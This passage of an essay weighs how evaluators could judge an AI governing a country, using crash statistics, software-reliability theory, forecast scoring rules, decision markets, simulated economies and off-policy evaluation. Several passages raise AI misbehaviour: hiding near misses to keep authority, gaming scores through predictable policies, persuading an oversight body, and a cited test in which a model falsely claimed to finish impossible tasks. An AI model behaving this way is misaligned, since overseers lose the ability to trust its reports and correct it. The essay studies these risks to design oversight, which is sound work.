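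By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271 million miles with no human at the wheel. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

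Waymo has therefore driven enough miles to answer Kalra and Paddock's question for injuries, but it says it still has too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. The results apply only to the roads where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped and urban. Waymo gathered most of the evidence while carrying passengers, after it had already judged the cars safe enough on other grounds.

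Waymo's safety data cover five of the metropolitan areas where it operates. It had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, but these clean records are not equally convincing.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Chance of none if Waymo were only as safe as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | less than 0.01% |

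A clean record becomes convincing once a human government would have been expected to have about three disasters over the same period. If human governments in similar countries have one disaster every 50 years on average, the expected number over the AI's six years is only 0.12. Evaluators would have to wait 150 years to show even that the AI was no worse.

### Evidence besides testing

Engineers faced this problem when software began to fly airliners. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. The demand was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

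*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why testing cannot establish that a program can be expected to run for a billion hours without failing. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for as long again. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, they would first have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours can give the program an even chance of running for a million without failure only if they more or less believed it would before the test began.

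Prior confidence matters for driverless cars too. Several researchers have revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, and one of them wrote *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list. It argues that nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety in advance, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much there was before.

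Littlewood and Strigini examined what could justify that earlier confidence. A developer's past success helps a little. If *n* earlier products all met the standard, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92 percent after ten successes. It also helps if the design is simple or differs only slightly from a trusted one, although any repair can introduce a new fault. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not match the world, and nobody could write a complete one for governing a country. Littlewood and Strigini would combine all this evidence with test results by Bayes' rule, but they expected it to fall far short of establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

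Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but denied that one numerical limit applies to every system. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the tests themselves were sound. They suggested that when no one can prove a system meets a strict requirement, society could openly accept a weaker one, as a political decision about risk.

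Another option is to design the overall system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. The British nuclear power guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite never assumed that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate systems.

A country could apply this to an AI governor by giving an independent body the power to block a declaration of war or a dangerous rise in debt. Evaluators can run 300 drills in which this body must stop a bad decision, though they can't stage 300 years of government. If the body succeeds every time, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 percent. Six years without a disaster put the AI's own risk below 39 percent a year. If the two fail independently, the combined risk is below roughly 0.4 percent a year. Showing that from the AI's record alone would take more than 700 years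 without a disaster. But independence is doubtful, because a situation that confuses the AI may also confuse the body's officials, and an AI that wanted to get past them could learn to persuade them.

### Small gains and rare losses

A governor can also get a good record by taking risks that rarely go wrong. It might let banks hold less capital, run down grain and vaccine stocks, and spend less on defence. Suppose these policies raise growth by 1 percentage point a year, but create a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that permanently destroys three-quarters of the economy.

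On average this is a bad policy. Each year, the expected size of the economy, compared with what it would otherwise have been, is multiplied by

1.01 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.25) ≈ 0.995.

After 30 years, the economy is on average about 14 percent smaller than it would have been under a careful governor. But there is a 55 percent chance that no disaster has happened by then, in which case the economy is 35 percent larger. In an established democracy, that growth lead of 1 percentage point a year would also just pass the conventional test for statistical significance, so this harmful policy will most likely look like a success.

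Over six years, 89 percent of governors that followed this policy would avoid disaster. A country that promoted whichever AI produced the most growth would tend to choose these governors over careful ones. The skewness penalty for investment funds would not correct this, because it responds only to losses that have already happened. An AI could follow such a policy without deceiving anyone. If its developers selected it for high growth in ordinary years, it might not have estimated the danger at all.

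### Near misses, stress tests and smaller disasters

Evaluators can shorten the wait by also counting *near misses*, events that could have become disasters, such as a bank surviving only because of an emergency loan. Suppose human governments have 20 near misses for every disaster. If an AI governor goes 15 years without a near miss, the rule of three gives a rate below 0.2 near misses a year. If the same ratio holds for the AI, its risk of disaster is below 1 percent a year. Showing this by counting only disasters would take 300 years without one.

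The weakness is that the ratio of 20 to 1 comes from human governments and may not hold for an AI. Waymo's crashes show that such ratios can change. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury but 95 percent fewer with a serious one, so the first figure understated the improvement in serious crashes. An AI governor could differ in the opposite direction, handling everyday trouble very well but making a few enormous mistakes. An AI also has a reason not to report near misses if each one reduces its authority, so someone else should count them.

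Stress tests are meant to expose weaknesses before they cause a disaster. They work well when danger grows steadily with some measurable load. An engineer who puts twice the expected weight on a bridge learns something about its safety under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, not because the load is too high. They regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability. An AI that handles a severe simulated bank run might still mishandle a mild one that coincides with a disputed election.

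Stress tests are more useful for assessing the country than for assessing the AI's judgement. Evaluators can calculate whether the banks would survive a 30 percent fall in house prices, or how long the grain stocks would last after a failed harvest. In the example above, these tests would reveal the missing capital and the empty stores in the first few years. But they cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test.

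Smaller disasters can also help predict larger ones. Clauset found that the sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths follow a *power law*, in which the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls by a fixed factor each time that size is multiplied by ten. By his estimate, about 30 percent of the wars that exceed a given size also exceed ten times that size. There were 51 wars above the threshold between 1823 and 2003, so the power law predicts about 0.8 wars as deadly as the Second World War in that period, and there was one. Varying the estimate by one standard error gives predictions from 0.5 to 1.4.

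That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but it depends on choosing the right starting point. The pattern changes below 7,061 deaths, so border skirmishes would be a poor guide to world wars. The method also fails if a governor prevents small disasters in a way that makes large ones more likely. An AI that rescued every failing bank would leave no small failures to count, and the banks would learn they could lend recklessly. In a power law this extreme, the theoretical average size is infinite, so one new war can greatly change the observed average. Even if evaluators knew how often disasters happen, they could not reliably estimate the expected harm from past cases.

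### Pooling countries that share one AI

If an AI governed 50 countries for six years without a disaster, evaluators would have 300 country-years of data and could apparently put the risk below 1 percent a year. Waymo similarly pools its record across cities and software versions because smaller groups would have less statistical power.

Pooling records from many countries can expose the kind of hidden risk described above. Suppose copies of the risk-taking AI govern 20 countries, and each country faces an independent 2 percent chance of disaster every year. A single country has an 89 percent chance of avoiding disaster for six years, but the chance that all 20 do is 9 percent (0.98 to the power of 120).

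This works only if the disasters are independent. Copies of one AI have the same flaws, so they may all fail at once if a situation that triggers a flaw arises everywhere at the same time.

| Source of each country's 2 percent yearly risk | Chance that 20 countries have six quiet years |
|---|---|
| Separate local events | 9% |
| Half local events, half a flaw that strikes everywhere at once | 28% |
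| A flaw that strikes everywhere at once | 89% |

In the last case, 20 countries provide no more evidence than one. They are also in more danger than countries with different governors, because none would be left unharmed to help the others.

Using a different AI system in each country would reduce the problem but probably not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running several versions together made failures rarer, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every program. AI systems that learned from much of the same text may have even more in common.

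Pooling records from many countries gives better evidence about local dangers, such as a bank failure caused by one country's property market, than about dangers that reach every country at once. If 20 countries governed by copies of one model get through the same pandemic, evaluators should count that as little more than one success.

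## Can decisions be graded by what was knowable at the time?

Suppose an AI governor spends $100 million on vaccines because it estimates a 20 percent chance of an epidemic next year, and the vaccines would prevent $2 billion of damage if one came. No epidemic comes, and the doses expire. If 20 percent was a fair estimate, the purchase was sensible, because its expected benefit was $400 million. If the real chance was 2 percent, the expected benefit was only $40 million and the purchase was a waste. A year without an epidemic looks the same in both cases, and outcome bias will lead many people to condemn the purchase either way.

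Grading a decision by the information available at the time keeps evaluators from mistaking bad luck for bad judgement. It also gives them far more evidence, because a governor makes thousands of choices for every annual growth figure, and that figure combines the effects of good and bad choices.

### Decision records

Before each important decision, the AI could file a record with an independent body, in a form it cannot change later. The record would list the options it considered (including doing nothing), the information it had, its reasons, and the probability of each important result under each option. Every forecast needs a date and a source that will settle it. For example, "unemployment will improve" is too vague to score, so the AI would instead give the probability that the statistics office will report unemployment below 6 percent for June 2033.

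Evaluators can then judge whether the reasons were sound. They can also score the forecasts as their dates pass, which requires much less judgement.

### The Brier score

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the actual result into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives them a worse one. *Scoring rules* began with weather forecasts, in work by Glenn Brier in 1950, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is

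(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*, so honesty is the best strategy. If the score were just the distance between *p* and *x*, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance would get the best expected score by reporting 100 percent.

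The table scores four invented forecasts by an AI governor and by the finance ministry's own staff.

| Forecast | AI | Ministry | Result | AI's score | Ministry's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is below 3% in December | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Unemployment is above 6% in June | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The new hospital opens by September | 60% | 50% | No | 0.36 | 0.25 |
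| The deficit is below 4% of output | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.125 | 0.165 |

Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5.

Such comparisons are fair only when all forecasters answer the same questions or the scores adjust for difficulty. An AI that chose its own questions could pick ones with nearly certain answers, so evaluators should choose many of the questions and have rival forecasters answer them too. A governor can also make its own forecasts come true, for instance by slowing construction after predicting that the hospital will open late. Evaluators should give most weight to results that the AI cannot easily bring about.

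### AI forecasters in late 2026

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. The result was not a fluke, since AI agents held five of the top ten places shortly before the contest ended, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company.

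Metaculus also compares teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual result. A gap of 0.26 means the bots typically gave that result about 0.3 percent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which means about 18 percent less probability. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

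The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, although the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI has not matched its superforecasters in a small sample of client work, and objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. That objection matters for a governor. Typical questions in the spring tournament concerned Tesla's deliveries that quarter and the price of petrol in April.

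A governor also needs *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

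Alexander writes that forecasters of both kinds have also underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

### How quickly forecasts add up

The Metaculus results show how many forecasts it takes to tell two forecasters apart. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95 percent range from a lead of 4.87 points to a deficit of 2.37. That range implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The years formula works for questions too, so detecting a 5-point gap would take

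7.84 × (18/5)² ≈ 100 questions.

An AI governor that recorded 500 forecasts a year would make the number needed in less than three months, though evaluators would have to wait for the outcomes. By comparison, detecting a 1.5-point effect on growth in an established democracy takes 24 years. Confirming a forecasting difference as small as 1.25 points would still take about 1,650 questions, or more than three years.

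These figures hold only if the questions are independent, but one recession could upset forecasts about jobs, tax revenue and house prices together. If the gaps between the two forecasters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.01 across a year's questions, 500 forecasts would contain as much information as 83 independent ones. Adding more forecasts that year could never raise the total above the equivalent of 100 independent ones. Evaluators should therefore spread the questions across unrelated subjects and several years.

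### Forecasts about rejected options

Suppose the AI must choose between two ways to help the long-term unemployed. It forecasts that retraining has a 60 percent chance of getting most of them into work within a year, and that posting them leaflets has a 5 percent chance. If it chooses retraining, evaluators never see what the leaflets would have done, so they cannot check the leaflet forecast or tell whether the AI was right to reject that option.

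Scoring only the chosen option also gives the AI a reason to choose badly. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast, where lower is better, is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 for retraining and about 0.05 for the leaflets. An AI that cared only about its score would post the leaflets and correctly predict that they would fail. Even if no AI had this motive, evaluators who promoted the one with the best score would tend to select an AI that favoured predictable policies over useful ones.

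An adviser has a similar reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager hiring one of two software developers. Current forecasts give A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B 80 percent. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70 and 80 can earn a reward only by improving the forecast for A. That forecast will be scored only if the manager hires A, so the expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent.

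### Choosing at random in a few cases

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts about every option can be the uniquely best strategy in a decision market only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They propose choosing at random and dividing each score by the probability of the option that was chosen.

Suppose a lottery that the AI cannot influence follows its recommendation 95 percent of the time and picks the alternative 5 percent of the time. Evaluators multiply the score by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in the first case and by 1/0.05, or 20, in the second. The AI's expected score is then

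0.95 × (1/0.95) × *B*₁ + 0.05 × (1/0.05) × *B*₂ = *B*₁ + *B*₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the expected Brier scores of its forecasts for the two options. The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by steering the choice towards a predictable option, and a false forecast about either option makes its expected score worse.

The drawback is that the government must sometimes choose an option it forecasts to be worse. With 1,000 decisions a year, a 5 percent lottery would overrule the AI about 50 times a year. If the rejected option is worse by $1 million on average, that costs $50 million. A 1 percent lottery would cost $10 million, but each overruled decision would then count a hundredfold in the total score, making it much noisier. Collecting 100 resolved forecasts about rejected options would also take ten years instead of two.

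Randomising also provides direct evidence about the AI's choices. If 950 cases each year follow the AI's advice and 50 do not, evaluators comparing the results would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations within the year. This could work for tax reminders, bus timetables or job programmes, where decisions are numerous and mistakes do little harm, but it should not be used to decide whether to go to war.

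### Ways to avoid the lottery

Some forecasts can be checked whichever option the AI chooses. Buying vaccine does not affect whether a new virus arrives from abroad, so evaluators can later calculate the value of both buying and not buying. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows how to score recommendations in such cases directly, by the value of the recommended action in the conditions that occurred. In the opening example, buying scores −$100 million in a year without an epidemic and $1.9 billion in a year with one. Over many such decisions, an AI that estimates the risks accurately should score well.

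Evaluators can also score forecasts against a *proxy* instead of the final result, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suggest in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. A proxy is evidence that is related to how good an option is and that the decision maker can check without choosing that option. Before choosing between two hospital sites, for example, the AI could forecast what an independent engineer would find at each. The engineer can survey both sites, even though the government will build on only one. But a proxy tests only part of the decision, since a site the engineer finds to be dry may still be too far from its patients.

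*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that two forecasters compete, with each scored on the chosen option by its own accuracy minus its rival's. If both have the same beliefs and answer honestly, each expects a score of zero whatever the government chooses, so neither gains by influencing the choice. The government can then always choose the best option. However, two copies of one AI may share a mistaken belief, and then neither would expose it.

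### Facts missing from the record

A record can contain only accurate forecasts and still lead officials to the wrong decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives an example in which someone must decide whether to replace a software system.

| Result | Value | Probability with the old system | Probability with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
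| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Expected value | | 7.6 | 7.45 |

The old system is slightly better. Now suppose the adviser reports a single probability of "failure", 30 percent for the old system and 25 percent for the new one. A decision maker who assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely values a failure at 2.5. The expected values become 7.1 for the old system and 7.8 for the new one, so the new system looks better. Every forecast would pass a test of accuracy, but merging the two kinds of failure reverses the decision.

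Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single adviser report the distinctions that matter and leave out the rest, though this is possible with two advisers. The second adviser can split the first one's categories further, and gains at the first one's expense if the extra detail changes the decision. The first adviser therefore does best by giving the simplest description to which no added detail would change the decision. A country could have a rival AI check its governor's most important records this way, although neither system can report a danger that both have missed.

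### Good forecasts and good choices

Even an excellent forecaster can govern badly. Two AIs could agree on every probability and still choose different policies because one gives more weight to growth and the other to safety. An AI could also predict a recession perfectly and do nothing to soften it, or fail to consider the best policy.

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring rare disasters. The risk-taking governor in the previous section created a 2 percent yearly chance of losing three-quarters of the economy. If it had reported that risk as zero, its expected score would have been worse by only 0.02², or 0.0004. A *logarithmic* score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, penalizes this error much more heavily, but only after the disaster has happened.

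Conditional forecasts can also be accurate without showing what a policy causes. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election, which may be accurate because a bad economy helps them win. Likewise, an AI might correctly forecast high inflation in the years when it raises interest rates, because it raises them when it expects inflation. That would not mean that higher rates cause inflation. Evaluators who want to know the effect of the AI's decisions still need lotteries, comparison places or tests in simulators.

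### Reasons and reviewers

The reasons an AI writes down may not be the ones that determined its choice. AI systems already misreport their work in simpler settings. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and falsely claimed to have finished them 29 percent of the time.

Evaluators can test an AI's stated reasons more easily than a minister's because they can rerun the AI's decision with one fact changed. Suppose the AI writes that it chose the eastern site for a hospital because the western site floods. If it still chooses the eastern site when the briefing describes the western one as dry, flooding was probably not decisive, provided that the AI did not recognize the test.

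Human reviewers may also be unable to judge the AI's reasons for a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people need not understand an authority's reasoning if they can independently assess its track record. Rost doubts they could do this for a far more capable AI. Rost adds that parliaments can delegate power to central banks because they can monitor the banks, whereas a very capable AI might understand its overseers much better than they understand it.

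Scored forecasts meet part of this objection, since a clerk can check whether inflation stayed below 3 percent. Grading the reasons for a decision is harder, because reviewers might mark down a sound decision they don't understand or approve a bad one with a persuasive explanation. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training AI on human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Scored forecasts should therefore count for more than reviewers' opinions when the two disagree, as long as the forecasts cover what matters in the decision.

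### Decisions with poor feedback

Scored forecasts are least useful for strategic and conceptual questions with poor feedback. In Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt is concerned with such questions mainly as they relate to the dangers of AI itself, but governments face similar ones when they rewrite a constitution or decide how much to spend on preventing a danger that may never appear. He adds that this kind of judgement may be hard to measure even when developers can improve it.

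One reply is that much of this work becomes easier to check with time. Nobody may be able to judge a trade negotiation plan in January, but by July the other countries will have made their offers, and some of the AI's predictions will have come true or failed. Evaluators can speed this up by requiring the AI to forecast intermediate steps, such as which country will make the first concession. They can also check after six months whether the reasoning in the original record held up.

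This reply works for plans whose results can soon be observed. It does not help with choices such as accepting a slightly higher risk of war in exchange for faster growth, because twenty peaceful years would not show whether the choice was wise, and experts might still disagree about it. A good record on questions that do get settled is only indirect evidence of how well the AI makes such choices. Relying on that record means predicting how well the AI's judgement carries over, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can check that prediction by measuring performance on the hard task itself.

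Greenblatt suggests that people could keep making the strategic choices while AI does other work, until later systems are fit to take over. A country could first widen its AI's authority in areas where most forecasts can be checked within a year or two, and let elected officials make the decisions whose forecasts can never be checked. But Greenblatt expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly once AI can do the rest, so the officials would face growing pressure to approve whatever the AI recommends.

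## Can simulated countries and replayed history supply the missing years?

Evaluators might not have to wait for real results if the AI could first govern a simulated country. Unlike a human leader, who gets one term in one set of circumstances, an AI can govern the same simulated decade a thousand times, with different harvests, oil prices and elections each time.

### A thousand terms in office

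For the invented country, six real years left a standard error of 1.2 points of growth a year. A thousand simulated six-year terms with the same yearly noise would reduce it to 3/√6,000, or about 0.04 points. A simulator also provides the second copy of the country that a perfect comparison requires. Evaluators can put the AI and a rival through identical simulated events, so that most of the luck cancels when they subtract one result from the other.

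Extra runs do nothing to make the simulator resemble the country, however. Suppose its estimates of how much a governor adds to growth are typically wrong by *b* points a year. A real record of *n* years has a typical error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the yearly noise. Any number of simulated years is therefore worth no more than

*n* = (*s*/*b*)²

real ones. With 3 points of noise, a simulator that is typically wrong by 1.5 points is worth 4 years in office. One that is wrong by only 0.5 points is worth 36 years, which is longer than almost any leader governs. Nobody yet knows how large *b* would be for a country governed by AI.

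### Recent experiments

Researchers have begun to let language models run simulated economies, or at least take part in them. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) had a language model set taxes or pensions in a simulated United States. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city of up to 1,000 households with its own government and central bank. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) filled a copy of a tourist town in Nepal with 100 AI agents. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) used the strategy game Civilization VI as its test.

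| Study | Did the AI govern? | Runs | Did the scoring model also help choose the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | Yes, it set tax or pension policy | 5 matched pairs for each comparison | Yes, in one of the two versions compared |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, but nobody graded how well | 3 with different random draws | No |
| Regmi and colleagues | No, agents were residents and business owners | 91 | No policy to choose |
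| Andrews and colleagues | Yes, it ran a civilization in a game | 23 | No |

The first study comes closest to grading a governor. Its simulator combines standard economic equations with household behaviour learned from US surveys. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model either chose policies directly or proposed several, tried them in the simulator and picked one. Some runs included an epidemic in 2020, which cut working hours to 88 percent of what households had planned and lowered productivity. Trying tax policies in the simulator first raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 8.9 percent without the epidemic and 10.3 percent with it. For pension policy, the gains were 2.1 and 2.7 percent.

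These gains compare two ways of using one AI, not an AI with a human government. The simulator that scored the policies had also helped choose them. Picking the best of many policies inflates its score, just as picking the best of many AI governors does. If the simulator's errors in estimating annual growth have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 100 policies with no effect would appear to add about 2.5 points a year. More runs would not shrink that figure, because the errors come from the simulator's equations. Evaluators should therefore score an AI in a different simulator from the one it uses to choose policies.

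The tax gains came largely from people working more. After rehearsal, the AI generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and total working hours in 2025 were 13 to 15 percent higher than under its direct decisions. But working hours were among the things the simulator predicted worst. About 24 percent of the survey records showed no working hours, while the model predicted zero hours for only 7 percent. Its typical error in predicting how much a household's hours would change was 94 percent as large as the normal variation in those changes.

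The AI's goal also mattered. When Mi and colleagues told it to maximize social welfare instead of GDP, rehearsal led it to choose higher income taxes, and GDP was 11 percent lower than when it decided without rehearsal.

### Would real people respond the same way?

A simulator can forecast well and still be unreliable for evaluating policy. In the same study, one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and capital, although the simulator missed the 2020 contraction. Such forecasts mostly test whether it can continue existing trends, but grading a governor requires knowing how the economy would respond to a change in policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships that held under one government may fail under the next.

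Economists' models also differ on such responses. Mi and colleagues simulated heavy early government borrowing in their own model and in an older one by the economist Mark Gertler. Output rose by 0.1 percent in theirs and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's. No real history shows what that borrowing would have done, so the comparison can't show which model is right. An AI governor that borrowed this way would get credit or blame depending on the simulator.

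Using language models to play the citizens does not solve the problem. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents out of the 100 in their simulated town. The agents spent only 3 to 4 percent of the money, while real households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. The error would grow as money changed hands. If everyone who receives money spends a share *m* of it, a payment of $100 eventually adds 100 × *m*/(1 − *m*) dollars of spending. That is $3 to $4 in the simulated town, but $25 to $100 with real households. An AI governor that sent out payments in a recession would look wasteful in this town even if the policy would work in a real one.

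Other parts of the town's economy were just as sluggish. A twelvefold rise in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.6 but had no detectable effect on wages, and owners changed only about 0.3 percent of menu prices. Replacing the language model behind the agents changed every outcome the study measured, and median wealth fell by 23 percent. A governor's grade could therefore depend on which model plays the citizens. If the same model plays both the governor and the citizens, the governor may also find them unusually easy to predict.

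The length of a run can also change the conclusion. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final positions in the wealth ranking was 0.96, which suggests that wealth rankings barely change. It fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. A policy that looks harmless over a short simulated term might prove harmful over a longer one.

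Feng and colleagues checked their city against known economic patterns. For example, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and richer households spent a smaller share of their income on food. These are sensible tests of realism, but a simulator could pass them all and still greatly overestimate the benefits of a tax cut. The researchers did not calibrate the city to real data, and they warn that it does not predict reality.

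They also found that language models occasionally make wild decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude, and added checks to block them. Those checks make sense when the aim is a realistic city, but evaluators testing an AI governor should record such decisions before blocking them, since one of them could ruin a real country.

### Too few runs, and what logs add

Wilkinson explains in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* that he turned to the strategy game Civilization VI after building a quiz about British government. GPT-5 scored 99 percent, but he concluded that the quiz measured recall and not the ability to govern. A full game of Civilization VI can last more than 300 turns, and early decisions limit what a player can do later.

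The models won only 3 of the 23 games, and the results did not distinguish the four model families. Running more games can solve this problem. Distinguishing a model that wins 20 percent of its games from one that wins 10 percent, with the usual error rates, would take about 200 games per model. At the study's cost of $31 to $229 a game, the comparison would cost about $12,000 to $90,000. Researchers have so far made little use of simulation's main advantage, which is that it can be repeated many times.

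Logs can reveal weaknesses with far fewer runs. The instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but the model did not make one in that time. The models also carried out only 48 to 66 percent of their stated short-term plans within ten turns, counting partly completed plans as half. The models may have had good reasons to abandon some plans, and Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checking would have won more games. Still, failing to look for threats regularly is a recognizable fault in a government, and officials could address it by scheduling the checks.

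Success in one simulated setting may not carry over to another. *EcoGym* (2026), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, had language models run three kinds of simulated business for a year. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about six times the net worth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a vending business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted more daily users to a content platform. Evaluators who tested AI governors in only one simulated country could easily pick the wrong governor.

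### Learning from other governments' decisions

Real data avoid the simulator's errors, but they record the results of other governments' decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. The traditional method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past cases where officials did what the AI would likely have done.

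Suppose an employment office drew lots to send 200 of 1,000 unemployed people to retraining, and gave the other 800 help with job applications. Of those retrained, 60 percent found work, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The AI would instead have retrained 80 percent of them. Each person's weight is the probability of their treatment under the AI, divided by its probability under the office's rule:

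- Retraining: 0.8/0.2 = 4
- Help with applications: 0.2/0.8 = 0.25

The office got 120 people into work through retraining and 320 through help with applications. The estimated employment rate under the AI is therefore

(120 × 4 + 320 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 56 percent,

compared with the office's actual 44 percent. The AI did not have to make a single real decision to produce this estimate.

The method requires knowing how likely officials were to make each choice, given everything about the case that affected both the choice and the result. Here the lottery sets those probabilities, so they are known. If officials had instead picked the most motivated people for retraining without recording their motivation, the estimated effect of retraining would include the effect of motivation. Ministers rarely choose by lot, and they don't record the probability that they would have chosen differently.

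Long sequences cause a worse problem, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. An AI that sets interest rates every quarter for six years makes 24 decisions. A past record directly shows the outcome of the AI's whole sequence only if the central bank made the same choice all 24 times. About 150 countries over 72 years would provide 1,800 six-year records. The table shows how many would match.

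| Chance that a past central bank made the AI's choice in any quarter | Share of records that match throughout | Matching records out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 144 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 8 or 9 |
| 50% | 0.000006% | 0 |

Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and proposes leaving out situations that barely affect the result. Other refinements weight each decision's immediate results separately. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that such refinements do not always reduce the variance, though under certain conditions they reduce it enormously.

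Weighting past cases cannot help evaluate an action that no past government took. If no country has ever replaced all its taxes with a single tax on land, there are no cases to weight. Evaluators would need a model to predict the result, and the doubts about simulators would apply to that model too. This is a serious limit, because new policies are one of the main reasons to want an AI governor.

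Off-policy evaluation works best when there are many separate decisions with quick results, such as tax audits or job programmes. The lottery from the previous section, which overrules the AI in 5 percent of cases, would provide suitable data. Evaluators could use that data to estimate how a new model version would have handled the old version's cases, before it governs anyone. No case would have a weight above 1/0.05 = 20.

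### Replaying 1979 and 2007

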